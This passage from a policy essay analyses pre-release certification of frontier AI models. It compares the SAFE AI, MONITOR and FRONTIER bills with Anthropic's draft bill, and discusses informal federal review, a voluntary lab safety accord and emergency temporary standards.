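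The loss from a 30-day approval delay is smaller if every model waits equally long. The old model stays on sale for an extra 30 days while the new one waits, and the new one gets the same extension when its successor waits. The developer and its customers still get each improvement a month late, and competitors that don't need approval gain an advantage. Delaying a model that helps doctors or defends hospitals against hackers also harms people who have no stake in the company.

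Much of the certification work can happen before a model is ready for release. Salvador would have the agency write requirements during training, so that only the final tests delay the release. An agency could also let a developer serve a small number of customers during those tests, if the developer can still withdraw the model. That option suits hosted access but not open-weight release, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Delay is therefore harder to avoid for open-weight models, though it is also easier to justify.

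An unpredictable review can be worse for a developer than a long one, because the developer can plan its launch and chip supply around a known wait of 30 days but not around a wait of anywhere from one week to six months.

### Who would write the requirements under the American bills

Congress can move quickly. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had revised it, and there were two rival proposals.

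*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who sets the standards and who does the testing. The FRONTIER entries below describe the July text.

| Bill | Who sets the requirements | Who tests | How it treats deployment |
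|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before both internal and external deployment |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator decides whether to approve a model | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Commerce sets minimum contents for safety frameworks, companies write the frameworks, and verifiers propose the tests | Independent verification organisations | Verifiers must assess internal use, and publishing weights can trigger a new report |

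The SAFE AI Act would come closest to a certification basis, because it would require models to meet government standards. In September, the campaign group ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other organisations had asked the Senate for similar measures, including binding standards written by the government and independent examination of models before internal and external use. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes".

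Hashim and colleagues report that CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If the agency couldn't write tests fast enough, it could give itself more time by limiting how quickly models improve. This power is drastic and wouldn't bind foreign developers of open models, but it is the only measure in the three bills that affects the pace of model development as well as the pace of rulemaking.

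Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The July *FRONTIER Act* might not be faster. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first suitable licence was issued, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier. Their first assessments could come 18 months or more after the bill became law. At its recent pace, Anthropic would make roughly four to seven major releases in 18 months.

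A more serious problem with the July text is that officials can raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The text covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Officials must review that figure at least every two years, taking account of improvements in efficiency, which usually call for a lower threshold. M would stay outside the law unless its developer trained it much further.

The bill sets a very broad standard for acceptable risk, which is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This standard would rarely go out of date, but two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about M. They might disagree, for example, about whether M's help to defenders outweighs its help to attackers. The department could reduce such disagreements through its minimum requirements for assessments.

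FRONTIER's rules on deployment are more detailed than its basic approach suggests. Publishing weights, or letting customers fine-tune a model, would count as a "substantial modification" if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to publish a new report, even if the model hadn't changed. Large developers would also have to send the government summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would leave out much military use. A developer that supplies a model under national-security secrecy could delay publishing its report if it sent it to the department first.

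These provisions change when a developer must report or reassess a model, but they don't set different pass marks for open and hosted models. A law could make that distinction more explicit. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball distinguishes "distribution modes", including open weights, fully open source, hosted access and running on a user's device. An agency could set requirements for each mode, although it would have to add categories for internal and military use.

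MONITOR would require approval before release, which matters most for open weights. In September, its sponsor praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Under MONITOR, a shortage of qualified verifiers could delay every developer at once.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would give the government less control. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. FRONTIER uses licences to check evaluators' methods, so Anthropic's bill would lack that check. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill could make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now.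 The word "imminent" is a particular problem for open weights, because the harm may come a year after release, when someone builds better tools around the model.

All of these bills depend on an office with the staff to carry them out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text establishes the responsible official in one line of its definitions, then assigns that official many regulations to write. The July text is also less specific about funding than an earlier draft, which would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

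### Federal review without a law

The US government already influences model releases without any of these bills. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's cooperation was officially voluntary, but the Center argues that the company had taken note of the export controls imposed on Anthropic the month before.

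This kind of informal review can adapt faster than any written standard, because officials have no text to amend. They can treat a hosted preview differently from a general release simply by asking. But developers can't prepare for unpublished requirements, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. An administration could also use the same power to punish a company it dislikes.

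OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The auditors could therefore start work before they have common standards to audit against. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline.

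Congress could keep some of this speed by letting an agency issue temporary requirements with legal force. It gave the Occupational Safety and Health Administration a similar power. When workers face a grave danger, the agency can issue an emergency standard immediately, but it is supposed to replace that standard with a permanent one within six months. The agency has rarely used this power, and courts have blocked most of the emergency standards that opponents challenged.

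An AI agency would need a clearer test for using the power. For example, Congress could allow a temporary requirement when two independent teams have shown that a model has a dangerous ability that no existing requirement covers. The requirement would apply to every model with that ability and expire after 180 days unless the agency had held a public consultation and adopted a permanent version. If M's skill at finding software flaws surprised the agency, the agency could immediately limit access to that skill to vetted customers, then use the 180 days to set a pass mark for everyone else.
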